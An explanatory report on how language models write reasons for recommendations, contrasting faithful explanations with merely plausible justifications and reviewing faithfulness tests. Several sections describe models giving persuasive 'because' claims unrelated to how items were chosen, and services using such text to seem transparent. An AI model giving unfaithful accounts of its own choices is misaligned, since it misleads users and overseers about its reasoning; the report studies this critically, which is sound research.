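# Plausible but unfounded reasons: how language models justify recommendations, and when users trust them too much

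## How a recommendation comes to carry a written reason

A recommender is a program that scores items (films, products, news articles) for a particular user and shows the ones with the highest scores. Many services now add a sentence or two beside each item explaining why it should suit the user. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, often writes this explanation. In *From latent factors to language*, Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025) built such a system for students and staff of the University of Mons in Belgium. It recommended *The Martian* with the explanation that the reader would love it because "like 'Guardians of the Galaxy' or 'Interstellar', it perfectly blends space adventure" with a hopeful story.

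That written reason contains several claims. Anyone can confirm that *The Martian* and *Interstellar* are both set in space, and the user can confirm that they liked *Interstellar*. But the word "because" also implies that the system recommended *The Martian* for its similarity to *Interstellar*, and the user can't check this from what is on the screen. Checking it would require knowing the real basis of the recommendation, meaning the data and computation that caused the film to appear, and what the language model had in its input when it wrote the reason.

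### How a recommender arrives at a score

Matrix factorisation is a standard recommendation method. It starts from a large table of ratings, with one row per film and one column per user, in which most cells are empty. It then finds two much smaller tables whose product approximates the known ratings. In the version that Manderlier and colleagues used, the first small table describes a few taste types, which are imaginary viewers who each have a rating between 1 and 5 for every film. The second describes each real user as a mix of these types, using weights that are never negative and add up to one.

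Take a user who is 0.6 of type A, 0.3 of type B and 0.1 of type C, and a film that the three types rate at 4.5, 3 and 2. (The numbers are invented.) The predicted score is the weighted average:

0.6 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.7 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 3.8

If 3.8 is higher than the user's scores for other films, the system recommends that film. The sum doesn't compare the film with *Interstellar*, and neither table has an entry for "space".

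A language model that is given the film's title and a list of films the user liked, then asked for a reason, can easily write "because you loved *Interstellar*". Its training text contained plenty about both films, so it needs none of the six numbers above. The reason is therefore only loosely connected to the score. If two of the ratings were swapped, so that type A gave the film 2 and type C gave it 4.5, the score would fall to 2.55 and the film would probably not be shown to the user. But the prompt would be unchanged, and the model would produce the same kind of sentence.

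Still, the sentence is partly true, because the weights came from the user's past ratings. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes the usual fitting procedure. The program adjusts both tables to shrink the squared gap between predicted and known ratings, with a penalty on large numbers so that it does not merely memorise the data. A top rating for *Interstellar* pulls the user's weights towards types that rate *Interstellar* highly, and those types may well rate *The Martian* highly too. The liked film therefore contributed indirectly, as did every other film the user rated, including the ones they disliked.

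How much did it contribute? For one kind of factor model there is an exact answer. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, were building a recommender for television shows, and they observed that the user's factors (the counterpart of the weights above) block any direct line from past viewing to present recommendation. But once the program has fixed the numbers for the shows, a formula gives the best factors for each user in terms of what that user has watched. Put the formula into the score, and the score becomes a sum with one term per show watched:

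predicted preference for show *i* = sum over watched shows *j* of (similarity of *i* and *j* for this user × confidence in *j*)

Confidence grows with the amount of viewing. "Because you watched it" is a fair summary if the named show's term is much larger than the rest, but misleading if its term is tiny and another show's is large. The taste-type model can't be split as neatly into a term for each show, because its weights must be non-negative and add up to one. A language model that receives only a list of liked titles has no such terms in its input.

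Older, simpler neighbourhood methods predict a rating by taking a weighted average of the user's own ratings for the most similar items, so "because you liked *Interstellar*" can refer to a rating actually used in the prediction. The same sentence may therefore describe how one recommender made its prediction but be only a guess about another, and the user cannot tell which.

Much of the real basis for a recommendation has little to do with the user's taste. Koren and colleagues give the example of Joe and *Titanic*. The average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe gives 0.3 less than most people, so a first estimate is 3.9 stars before the program has considered what Joe likes. At Mons, the tables came from about 3.9 million ratings by some 135,600 people, and each participant had supplied ten of those ratings. To spread recommendations over more of the catalogue,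 the researchers also drew three films at random from a pool of up to twenty with predicted scores of 4 or more, with odds proportional to the score. The invented film, at 3.8, would not have qualified. A full account of why *The Martian* appeared would have to include that draw, but none of the prompts includes it.

### What the writer of the text has to go on

Research on language models in this role is new. Said (2024), in *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models*, searched a large computing bibliography for work published between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and November 2024. Of the 232 papers found, only six used a language model to write explanations of recommendations. Most of the others mentioned language models, recommendations and explanations without combining them. A search of one bibliography will miss some papers, and this one is now nearly two years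 old. An important difference among the six studies is what information the text generator receives.

At Mons, a conventional recommender selects the film, and a language model then writes the reason for the choice. The model has only the information that the designers put in the prompt. Manderlier and colleagues tried different prompts. One used the taste types and the user's weights. Another used only the title and genres of the recommended film and of films the user had rated four stars or higher, and the researchers state that reasons of this kind do not reflect how their recommender works. A further version combined the two sources.

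However, a language model with access to the real basis for a recommendation may still not report it. The prompt that drew on the weights also included an instruction not to mention them. It asked for "insightful advice" in at most two sentences, and for text that would spark curiosity. The taste types are also just unnamed columns of numbers. The researchers had the language model turn each column into a short character sketch, with titles such as "The Epic Enthusiast" and "The Dark Explorer", so even the best-informed reason rests on the same model's earlier interpretation. *Generative LLMs for educational recommendation* describes a stricter design for a system that recommends online courses. The language model only phrases evidence that the system has retrieved about the learner and the course, and is never used as a source of knowledge or to rank options.

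A language model can also choose the items itself. The user's history and the candidate items go into the prompt as text, and the model returns a title and a reason together. In one of the studies that Said reviewed, Silva and colleagues did this with ChatGPT and 94 participants, asking the model for films to watch and films to avoid. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces how this design developed into software agents that remember the user, call outside tools and revise their choices. It lists ByteDance's HLLM, Kuaishou's OneRec and Amazon's Rufus among the commercial systems that already use language models.

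Although a language model makes the recommendation itself, it has no record of the computation behind the choice when it writes the reason. It has only the input that led to the pick and any text it has written so far. If it names the film first, it composes the reason to fit a title it has already written. When it writes out its deliberation before naming a film, that text does feed into the pick, but only a test can establish whether it decided the choice of film.

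The remaining design predates ChatGPT and trains a text generator on users' reviews. The generator receives a numerical code for the user and another for the item, and training pushes its output towards what that user wrote about that item. Given a new pair, it produces the kind of review that user might write. Some versions also use the same codes to predict the rating, but this does not make the text a description of how the rating was predicted. Reviewers write about a film or product after watching or buying it. They don't describe the computation that led to a recommendation, so the generator has no examples of such a description to imitate.

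Guo and colleagues, whose study is also among the six in Said's review, used a similar design with a different starting point. They trained models on more than 2,000 explanations of film recommendations that people had rewritten by hand to a high standard. The models were therefore trained to give what a careful writer considers a good reason, which again may not be why the recommender chose the film.

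Some systems combine these arrangements. Wang and colleagues describe systems in which a language model summarises a user's tastes or encodes item descriptions, and a conventional recommender uses the result as input. The language model's output is then part of the real basis for the recommendation, even though the conventional recommender chooses the item.

### From fixed templates to text for every item

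Machine-written reasons are much older than language models. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (Nunes and Jannach, 2017), which reviewed 217 studies, traces the idea to the early expert systems, many of which advised doctors. Those programs justified their advice by printing the chain of rules they had applied. The printout closely reflected the computation, but people outside the field found it hard to follow, and it was often useful only to the engineers debugging the system.

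Recommenders for the general public mostly used templates instead, which are fixed sentences with slots. Tintarev's inaugural lecture, *Whom are you Explaining to, and Why?* (2023), shows examples from earlier experiments. One lists the film's genres and adds that other users rated it 4 out of 5 on average. Another warns that the film belongs to a genre the user does not want to see, then names two of its stars. Somebody has to write every template, and every slot needs a database field to fill it. A service that stores genres, actors and average ratings can produce sentences only about those, and all its users read much the same thing.

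A language model removes both limits. The designer writes one prompt, and the model generates a different text for each pair of user and item, drawing on whatever its training data contained about the film. In its prompts, the Mons team asked for similarities of theme, tone, style or emotion "rather than just genre overlap", which a table of ratings does not record. The model mainly saves human labour, the shortage of which had kept the number of templates small. The Mons team still needed eight graphics processors to run its model.

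With that freedom, a model can find a link between almost any two films. One participant at Mons read that *Iron Man* has "a complex character and deeper themes, much like 'Gone Girl'". A template that could only compare genres would probably not have paired a superhero film with a thriller about a missing wife. Whether or not a reader finds the pairing apt, the sentence is no evidence that *Gone Girl* affected the score. Said concludes that language models tend to justify recommendations by giving reasons the item could suit the user, whereas an explanation in the strict sense would report the real basis for the recommendation.

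### What a written reason is for

Whether that matters depends on what the reason is meant to achieve. Tintarev and Masthoff (2012) distinguish seven aims in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, and much of the later research has adopted them. The last column applies each aim to *The Martian*.

| Aim | What the reason should do | Success in the example |
|---|---|---|
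| Transparency | Show how the system works | The user learns how the film got its score |
| Scrutability | Let users correct the system | The user can fix a wrong assumption about their taste |
| Trust | Raise confidence in the system | The user expects the next picks to be good |
| Effectiveness | Help users decide well | A user who would dislike the film skips it |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | The user watches it |
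| Efficiency | Speed up the decision | The user decides in seconds |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use | The user enjoys the experience |

These aims can conflict, as the two researchers point out, so evaluators have to state which one they are measuring. If a user would dislike the film, a persuasive reason encourages them to watch it, while an effective one helps them decide against it. Tintarev recalls an experiment in which personalised reasons left people more satisfied but led them to worse decisions. Transparency depends directly on the reason reflecting the real basis for the recommendation. So does scrutability, because users can hardly correct an assumption that the text conceals. Effectiveness requires at least true statements about the film. But a reason with no connection to the computation can still persuade users, satisfy them and gain their trust.

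Trust is what users say they feel towards a system, usually on a questionnaire. Reliance is whether they act on its advice. A user may report high trust in a streaming service but never watch what it suggests, or let the next film play without having any opinion of the service. Trustworthiness is a property of the system itself, and Wang and colleagues use the word for a recommender that deserves its users' trust.

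Misplaced trust is trust or reliance greater than the quality of the advice warrants. Suppose a written reason makes people more willing to watch a film, by the same amount whether the film would suit them or bore them. The extra reliance does no harm if the film suits them but is misplaced if it bores them, and they cannot tell which will happen by reading the reason.

Tintarev's lecture gives figures for "too much" trust in AI advice. People were right 94% of the time when the system was right, and wrong 75% of the time when it was wrong. These figures measure decisions, so they are evidence about reliance more than about trust. They also need to be compared with figures for people who decide alone, since a case that misleads a system may mislead an unaided person too.

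## The difference between explaining and justifying

Said's distinction between explaining a recommendation and justifying it predates ChatGPT by about forty years. It comes from work on medical advice programs, where justifications were harder to produce than explanations.

### A program that could not defend its advice

In the 1970s, researchers at MIT wrote the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program to help doctors set doses of the heart drug digitalis. A useful dose is close to a poisonous one, and some patients are more sensitive than others. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) reproduces the program's account of how it checked for one kind of sensitivity. The program set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 if the calcium level in the blood was above 10, and to 1 if the level was normal.

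The program produced this account by translating its own code into English, so the account always matched what it did. But the account left out the medical reason for lowering the dose. Digitalis and excess calcium both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, and several pacemakers working at once can set off a dangerous rhythm. The programmers knew this when they wrote the rule, but the program could lower the dose correctly without it. Swartout compares this to baking, where a cook can follow a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

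He called the missing part a justification, meaning an account of why the program's actions are reasonable given the principles of medicine. Users wanted one. In informal sessions in 1979, medical students and fellows tried the program and asked questions aloud. Some asked how it had calculated a figure, but others asked why a step made sense, such as a temporary cut in the dose. (The patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.)

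The easiest remedy would have been to write out the medical reasons by hand and attach one to each step. Swartout objected that programmers can change the code without changing the text, which then no longer describes what the program does. His system, XPLAIN, wrote the dosing program itself. It started with a goal, such as anticipating poisoning, along with a store of facts about the heart and a store of general rules. One rule was that a patient with a condition that makes a drug more dangerous should get less of it. XPLAIN matched the rule to the facts, generated the instruction about calcium, and kept a record of the match. When a doctor asked why the program requested the calcium level, the answer came from that record.

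A justification in Swartout's sense therefore had to be both medically sound and the reasoning that led to the step being included in the program.

### How justifications came loose from the program

Recommender researchers kept the word "justification" but no longer required it to reflect how the program works. Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan (2019), in *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation*, contrast an honest account of how a system selects items with a justification, a plausible description that may have no connection to the algorithm. They credit the distinction to Vig, Sen and Riedl (2009), in *Tagsplanations*.

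Vig and colleagues built written reasons out of tags, the short labels such as "quirky" that users of the film site MovieLens attach to films. Vig (2010) gives an example in *Intelligent Tagging Interfaces*: "We recommend Fargo because it is very quirky and Maria likes quirky movies." The system uses Maria's ratings of films tagged "quirky" to estimate how much she likes that quality. It infers that the tag suits *Fargo* if people who like quirky films also tend to rate *Fargo* highly. Neither estimate requires knowing how the recommender ranked *Fargo*, so the sentence could accompany any recommender's output.

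More than 80% of the people who evaluated the best version of the display agreed that it helped them understand why the site had recommended the film. This was only their impression, which a display unrelated to the ranking could also create. Users also preferred subjective tags such as "funny" and "poignant" to factual ones, which are easier to prove wrong.

In a different system, Maria's sentence would be an explanation. Balog and colleagues built a recommender that ranks films by tags. The weight of each tag is the user's average rating, on a scale from −1 to 1, of the films with that tag. If Maria had rated three quirky films at 1, 0.8 and 0.6 (invented numbers), the weight for "quirky" would be 0.8. "Because you like quirky films" would then refer to a number used to compute the score, and Maria could change her recommendations by changing that number. The researchers report that their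 method performs comparably to conventional ones in a standard test. So a recommender can use a readable computation without losing much accuracy, at least for films that users have already tagged.

Balog and Radlinski (2020), in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, draw the same distinction. They wanted genuine explanations, so they had each crowd worker choose a film for a stranger and write the reason, believing that people can explain choices they make themselves. The results were mixed. One worker, told to be transparent, recommended *The Lion King* to someone whose tastes included romantic comedies, mysteries, documentaries and biographies, and wrote that the film "is a combination of them all". Other workers voted this the best pairing of film and transparent reason for that person.

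When recipients scored the reasons on the seven aims described earlier, the scores for different aims were strongly correlated. Satisfaction in particular correlated with many of the others. A high score for transparency may therefore partly mean that the recipient liked the text.

Language models have made the difference between explaining and justifying easier to see. In *Leveraging ChatGPT for Automated Human-centered Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Silva, Marinho and colleagues, 2023), each participant received two films picked by ChatGPT and two drawn at random from a pool of 594 popular titles. In a separate request for each film, ChatGPT then wrote a reason for recommending it. Half the requests told it to use the participant's tastes, so it sometimes wrote a personal reason for a film chosen at random. Said contrasts such texts with the output of techniques like LIME and SHAP,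 which analyse the model that made the prediction.

Silva and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT's texts are "rather justifications". But in the same sentence they say these texts inform participants why the item "was recommended", which is what an explanation does. No text about a participant's tastes could have explained why the random films were recommended. If researchers can blur the two meanings while defining them, we can hardly expect users to keep them apart.

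### Factual, faithful and plausible

Much of the confusion comes from using "true" for two different properties. A written reason is *factual* if its statements about the item and the user are accurate, and *faithful* if it matches the real basis of the recommendation.

A hypothetical recommender gives a film points for being among the week's most-watched titles, and more points if the user has given high ratings to other films by its director. It ignores plots and casts. One user has given five stars to *Gravity* and to two films by Christopher Nolan. *The Martian* is among this week's most-watched films, and the database wrongly lists its director as Nolan instead of Ridley Scott. The points for popularity and for the director put *The Martian* at the top of the user's list. The rating for *Gravity*, which Alfonso Cuarón directed, adds no points.

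| | Faithful | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual** | "Recommended because it is one of this week's most-watched films." | "Recommended because you gave *Gravity* five stars, and this is also about a stranded astronaut." |
| **Not factual** | "Recommended because you gave two Christopher Nolan films five stars, and he directed this one." | "Recommended because you gave *Gravity* five stars, and Sandra Bullock stars in this one too." |

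A reader can catch the errors about Nolan and Bullock by checking the film's credits. The wrong director points to a real fault in the database, although the reader can't tell whether the mistake affected the ranking or the language model made it up.

The reason about the stranded astronaut is the hardest to recognize as misleading. Both of its facts are true, and only the "because" is false. As with *Interstellar* earlier, the user can't check that from the screen. Looking up the facts may even mislead the user further, since each detail that turns out to be true makes the rest more credible.

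A reason is *plausible* if readers find it convincing, whether or not it is true in either sense. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on the reasons language models give for their own outputs, points out that plausibility depends on the reader. Technical terms may convince a layperson, while a doctor would notice the flawed reasoning. Similarly, the claim about Sandra Bullock might persuade someone who has never heard of *The Martian* but not someone who has seen it. A reason can also be true in both senses without being plausible. The sum of 2.7, 0.9 and 0.2 in the taste-type example is the exact basis of the score, but few people would accept it as a reason to watch a film.

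Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models are especially good at plausibility, because developers optimise them to give coherent and helpful answers and because the models tend to agree with the user. They are much less confident about faithfulness, partly because a model has no record of how it reached its answer and partly because asking for a reason may change the answer. They conclude that high plausibility can hide a lack of faithfulness. They also criticise the usual methods for measuring faithfulness, so they do not claim to know how common the problem is.

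### Why plausible reasons could mislead many people

*Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) combines factuality and faithfulness in a single standard, broad truthfulness. A reason is narrowly truthful if it avoids false statements, and broadly truthful if it also avoids giving the user a wrong picture of the system. The paper divides faithfulness into sincerity (the reason is consistent with the recommended action) and transparency (the reason gives real insight into the mechanism).

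A faithful reason may leave out details that are not essential, but it is hard to say which details those are, and Maes and colleagues set no threshold. For example, "One of this week's most-watched films" doesn't mention the director. If *The Martian* would have come fifth without the points for Nolan, it is unclear whether the reason has left out something essential.

They give two invented examples about *The Bourne Identity*. In the first, the recommender uses only other people's ratings, but the written reason is that the film has a spy hero like those in the user's favourites. The film does have such a hero, but the reason is unfaithful because the system didn't use that information. They correct it to say that people who liked James Bond and *Mission Impossible* also liked this film. In the second, the recommender uses film attributes, and the written reason is that *The Bourne Identity*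 is "also in Paris", like *Casino Royale*. They replace this error with the true statement that it is also an action-packed spy film with famous actors.

But that second correction makes the reason faithful only if the recommender used those attributes. If it didn't, the correction replaces a detectable error with an undetectable one. In the table above, this would mean replacing Sandra Bullock with the stranded astronaut. A service that checks only the facts could therefore end up giving more of the reasons that readers are least able to question.

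Maes and colleagues call a reason misleading when it is both inaccurate and persuasive. A false reason that convinces nobody does little harm. The researchers expect language models to make misleading reasons more common, because the models write confident text, tailor it to each user, and do so cheaply for millions of people. A service could lead large groups to choose items for false reasons while appearing transparent. It could also use these reasons to look more advanced or more respectful of privacy than it is. For instance, it might select films by the user's age and sex but display a reason about the films' plots.

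The people best placed to prevent misleading reasons have an interest in persuasion. *The Martian* earns more if people watch it, and so may the service that recommends it. Maes and colleagues note that owners, developers and suppliers may all be tempted to overlook how misleading a reason is. However, they argue that this risk exists without measuring it. Much of their evidence on persuasion comes from other fields, such as misinformation, and they describe research on misleading explanations as limited and scattered. Choosing the wrong film also matters less than holding a false belief about the news, and a bored viewer can stop watching.

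### The case for justifications

Someone choosing a film mostly wants to know about the film. They will probably find it more useful to read that *The Martian* is about a stranded astronaut than that it is one of the week's most-watched titles, even though only its popularity affected the ranking. A justification can therefore help a user decide better than an explanation would. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, lists effectiveness as serving users and transparency as serving model designers.

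The real basis for a recommendation may also be impossible to explain usefully. Balog and colleagues note that many recommenders are too complex to describe in terms that people can follow, and that some companies want to protect their technology, though this secrecy does not help users. Even a readable program can produce unhelpful explanations. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor accurately reported that it had moved a thyroid condition from one list to another, but Swartout thought this bookkeeping was more likely to confuse doctors than to enlighten them.

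People don't hold each other to such a standard either. If a bookseller recommends a novel by saying it has the same dry humour as the customer's last purchase, she has given a good reason to buy it. She isn't obliged to add that the shop stocks the book because the publisher offered a discount.

Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly defend language models' reasons as arguments for a person to weigh, without assuming that the reasons describe how the model reached its conclusion. In their medical example, the model presents evidence for and against several possible diagnoses, and the doctor decides.

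### What "because" claims

The comparison is flawed because the bookseller's remark is about the book, while "Recommended because you gave *Gravity* five stars" is a claim about how the service chose its recommendation. If the bookseller had said, "I picked this out for you because of the novel you bought last month," when she was working through a list of overstocked titles, she would have been lying, even if the customer loved the book.

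Readers have good reason to take "because" literally. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on explanation, discusses the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, the norms that people expect a speaker to follow. Roughly, speakers should be truthful, relevant and clear, and give as much information as the listener needs. Listeners also draw conclusions from what a speaker chooses to mention, so a user who sees their rating of *Gravity* in a written reason will naturally assume that the rating influenced the recommendation.

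If the user then wants fewer space films, they may lower that rating, but *The Martian* will stay where it was. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but they also suggest treating reasons as arguments. These positions are compatible if different actions need different information. The user needs true facts about *The Martian* to decide whether to watch it, and they need to know the real basis for the recommendation if they want to change what the service shows next.

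A justification can also make a recommendation look better supported than it is. Suppose that 60% of a service's recommendations suit a particular user, and that its language model produces an equally convincing reason for every film. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a film suits the user after they have read a convincing reason is

(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6

so the existence of the reason has told them nothing. If the model produced convincing reasons for every suitable film but for only half of the unsuitable ones, the chance would rise to

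(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75

A user who takes "because" as a sign that the service has matched the film to their taste acts as though something like the second calculation applied. In practice, the truth may lie between the two calculations. In Silva and colleagues' study, ChatGPT also wrote reasons for the random films, but participants found those reasons less convincing on average. The details in a reason can also help users decide, for example if they can't stand films about people on their own. But a model that has to give reasons why a film suits someone will tend to leave out the details that count against it. The medical proposal avoids this by calling for evidence on both sides.

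How do the two positions fare on the stranded astronaut? Its defenders are right that the fact is true and helps the user choose. Their critics are right that *Gravity* had no effect on the ranking. The objection is to the word "because", so the service can keep the useful fact and change the wording:

> "We recommended this film because it is popular this week and our records list Christopher Nolan as its director. If you liked *Gravity*, you may like it too, since it is also about a stranded astronaut."

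The first sentence is an explanation and the second is an honest justification. Naming the director also gives the user a chance to spot the mistake in the database.

Deleting "Recommended because" would not be enough, because under a heading such as "Picked for you", "You gave *Gravity* five stars" would still suggest a cause. Many services also can't state the real basis for a recommendation in a sentence. Maes and colleagues ask that justifications at least make their uncertainties and approximations clear. A service could do this by adding: "Our system ranked this film using many people's ratings. An AI wrote this note afterwards and had no information about the ranking."

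## Tests of whether the written reason matches the real basis

A note saying that an AI wrote the reason without seeing the ranking would be true of only some services. Researchers can find out which ones by testing the reason against the system that made the recommendation, without human readers. They can check the facts in the reason, rerun the recommender without the evidence the reason cites, or measure whether the reason helps an observer predict how the recommender will respond to changed input.

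### Checking the facts

The simplest check compares each claim with a record. A program can look up whether Sandra Bullock appears in *The Martian* and whether the user's log contains a five-star rating for *Gravity*. The log matters because a language model can write just as fluently about tastes the user doesn't have. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) includes some prompts written to keep true information about the user's preferences out of the text.

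This check measures whether a reason is factual, although some researchers call this faithfulness. *HELM* (2026), a framework for evaluating recommenders built on language models, defines faithfulness as accurately reflecting the rationale for the recommendation. However, the automatic part of its test only checks that the attributes in the text match the item's data. The reason about the stranded astronaut would pass because *The Martian* has one. HELM also asks experts to rate the text on a five-point scale, but an expert who sees only the text and the film can't tell whether *Gravity* affected the ranking either.

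### Deleting the cited evidence

Testing whether a recommendation is really based on the stated reason requires changing the recommender's input. In the deletion test, a researcher removes the cited evidence, runs the recommender again and sees whether the recommendation changes.

In the taste-type example from the start of the report, the three types rated the film at 4.5, 3 and 2, and the user's predicted score was 3.8. The written reason was "because you loved *Interstellar*". Suppose the user also rated *The Fugitive* highly, though the reason doesn't mention it. The researcher deletes one rating at a time and refits the user's weights. All the numbers are invented.

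| Rating deleted | Refitted weights (A, B, C) | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.7 + 0.9 + 0.2 | 3.80 |
| *Interstellar* (cited) | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 2.475 + 1.05 + 0.2 | about 3.73 |
| *The Fugitive* (not cited) | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.35 + 1.2 + 0.6 | 3.15 |

Without *Interstellar* the score falls by less than 0.08, and without *The Fugitive* it falls by 0.65. If the best rival film scores 3.5 in every run, the recommendation survives the first deletion but not the second. "Because you loved *The Fugitive*" would have been much closer to the real basis, even if it made a less appealing sentence. (In practice the rivals' scores also move when the weights change, so the researcher has to recompute the whole list.)

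A small drop doesn't always rule out the cited film, because another film may provide the same evidence. Suppose the user also loved *Gravity*, which the three taste types rate almost exactly as they rate *Interstellar*. If the researcher deletes only one of the two ratings, the other keeps the weights roughly the same. If the researcher deletes both, the weights might become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the score would be 2.9. Testing one film at a time would suggest that neither space film mattered, even though together they mattered more than *The Fugitive*.

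The researcher can avoid this mistake by deleting films in every combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional film. Each participant at Mons supplied ten ratings, which would require 1,024 versions of the history.

Chance can also distort the result. The Mons system drew its three films at random from a pool, so a rerun on unchanged data might drop *The Martian* anyway. A fair test has to compare the scores or repeat the draw many times. Even a clear result supports only part of the written reason. If deleting the *Interstellar* rating had removed *The Martian* from the list, this would show that the rating mattered, but not that the shared setting in space did.

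Some systems search the user's history for a small set of items whose removal would change the recommendation, then present those items as the reason. Such a reason passes the deletion test by design but may not be plausible. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) notes that an obscure or barely relevant item can pass the test and still seem odd to the user. It reports that one such method, ACCENT, can also pick items whose popularity doesn't match the user's habits. Filtering the history with a language model before the search brought the reasons closer to the user's usual mix of popular and lesser-known items. That probably makes them more convincing, but the filter may have removed items that influenced the score more than the ones presented.

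### Predicting what the system will do

A reason can pass the deletion test and still omit something more important, because the test checks only the evidence the reason cites. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader test, based on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how a model will behave on related inputs.

In their test the observer is another language model. It sees a question, the tested model's answer, and a slightly different question, then predicts the answer to the new question. It makes one prediction without the tested model's explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

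normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3. A gain of 1 means the observer can predict every answer, 0 means the explanations don't help, and a negative gain means they make the observer less accurate.

This test can catch both false and incomplete reasons from the hypothetical recommender in the previous section, which counted only popularity and the user's ratings for the listed director. Lowering the rating for *Gravity* wouldn't change the recommendation of *The Martian*, so a reason that credits this rating would make the observer's prediction worse. "One of this week's most-watched films" would help the observer predict what happens when the film drops out of the charts, but not what happens when someone corrects the director's name in the database.

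The result depends on which changes the researchers try. Mayne and colleagues point out that changing one factor at a time misses how factors combine. But if the new question differs too much from the first, the observer needs knowledge that no explanation of the first answer would contain. They therefore took both questions from real records that differed in at most two features.

### Why resemblance to a review proves little

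Much of the research on text about a separate recommender scores the text by its resemblance to the review that the user wrote about the item, instead of using deletion or prediction. The traditional measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and short phrases that the two texts share.

Suppose a system recommends *The Martian* because it is one of this week's most-watched films, and the user then reviews it as "a funny, hopeful film about a stranded astronaut." A generated reason that describes "a funny, hopeful film" would score well against this review. The true reason, "Recommended because it is one of this week's most-watched films," would score close to zero. *FIRE* (2025), which proposes an alternative to this scoring method, gives examples from Tripadvisor, Amazon and Yelp data in which fluent generated text offers generic praise and doesn't reflect the model's decision.

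In *XRec*, Ma, Ren and Huang (2024) replaced BLEU and ROUGE with measures that compare meaning, because "the weather is cold" and "it's freezing" mean the same thing but share no wording. One of the new measures asks a language model to judge how similar two texts are. Since reviews can be subjective and indirect, they also had a language model rewrite each review as an explicit reason for choosing the item. But the rewritten text still comes from the review, so a generator that matched it perfectly would have learned why people say they like a book. This is useful for writing justifications but doesn't show why a recommender selected the book.

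XRec receives some information about behaviour. One part of the system analyses the network of users and items and turns each user and item into a numerical code. An adapter translates these codes into a form the language model can process, and the system inserts them at every layer of the model. The prompt also contains short profiles of the user and the item, with an instruction to explain in at most 50 words why the user would interact with the item. Training updates only the adapter and leaves the language model fixed.

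Mishra, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "XRec"*, repeated the experiments on books, local businesses and places from Google Maps. They confirmed that almost every text was different, but did not find that XRec consistently beat older systems. On books, their version scored 0.398 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, against 0.412 in the original paper and 0.404 for an older system called PETER. Their similarity score from a language model was 67.1, against 82.6 in the original. That gap is weak evidence about XRec, because they used a different language model as the judge and it gave lower scores throughout.

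They then tested whether the codes mattered by giving the adapter the same random codes for every user and item, which should lower the scores if the text depended on the user's behaviour. The score from the language model fell from 67.1 to 57.3, and BERTScore fell from 0.398 to 0.242. However, they evaluated this version on only 300 texts, a tenth of the test set, and stopped its training early. Removing the codes altogether gave a similar language-model score of 57.8, but it also changed how the texts were written. They had typically begun with phrases such as "The user would enjoy", but many now became chatty or simply described the book, so some of the lost points may reflect style.

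In another reproduction, *Revisiting XRec*, Brița, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found instead that the part of the system that analyses the network did not improve the explanations. They attribute the gains to the adapter, which can learn a general hint about how to do the task. If they are right, XRec's scores depend little on what it has learned about other people's behaviour. The disagreement remains open, but settling it wouldn't establish that the text is faithful, because even if the codes help, they help XRec produce text that resembles rewritten reviews. Mishra and colleagues consider XRec's complete independence from the recommender its biggest limitation. They suspect the problem is worst for unusual recommendations, which are often the ones users most want explained.

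### When the user's history contains mistakes

Real user histories include accidental clicks, gifts and purchases by other members of the household. A recommender may still rank the same item first, for much the same reasons, despite a stray click. If so, the written explanation should also stay much the same.

*RobustExplain* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a language model's written reason changes when the customer's purchase history is altered. The researchers invented a shop with 200 products and 100 customers, and used 20 of the customers in the evaluation. A model received a customer's history and an item, and wrote a reason connecting the two. The researchers then altered the history and asked for a new reason for the same item. They added random purchases, shuffled the order, mixed in purchases from categories the customer rarely used, replaced some purchases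 to imitate changing tastes, or removed details such as dates and ratings. They applied each type of change at five strengths, which produced 500 pairs of texts for each of four language models.

The average similarity was 0.509, on a scale where 1 means identical. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 0.532, while the two smallest, with 7 and 8 billion, each scored 0.492. The paper's statement that larger models were up to 8% more stable comes from this difference.

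The similarity score combines shared words, keywords and phrases with similar length, so a paraphrase with exactly the same meaning loses points, and a score near 0.5 doesn't mean that half the reasons changed. Similarity fell by only 1.7% from the mildest changes to the most severe, and shuffling the purchases had about the same effect (0.506) as adding random ones (0.509). If noise in the history were the main cause, severe noise should lower similarity much more than mild noise. Much of the difference may therefore be ordinary variation in how a language model words its answers. Asking the model twice for a reason from the same unaltered history would measure that variation.

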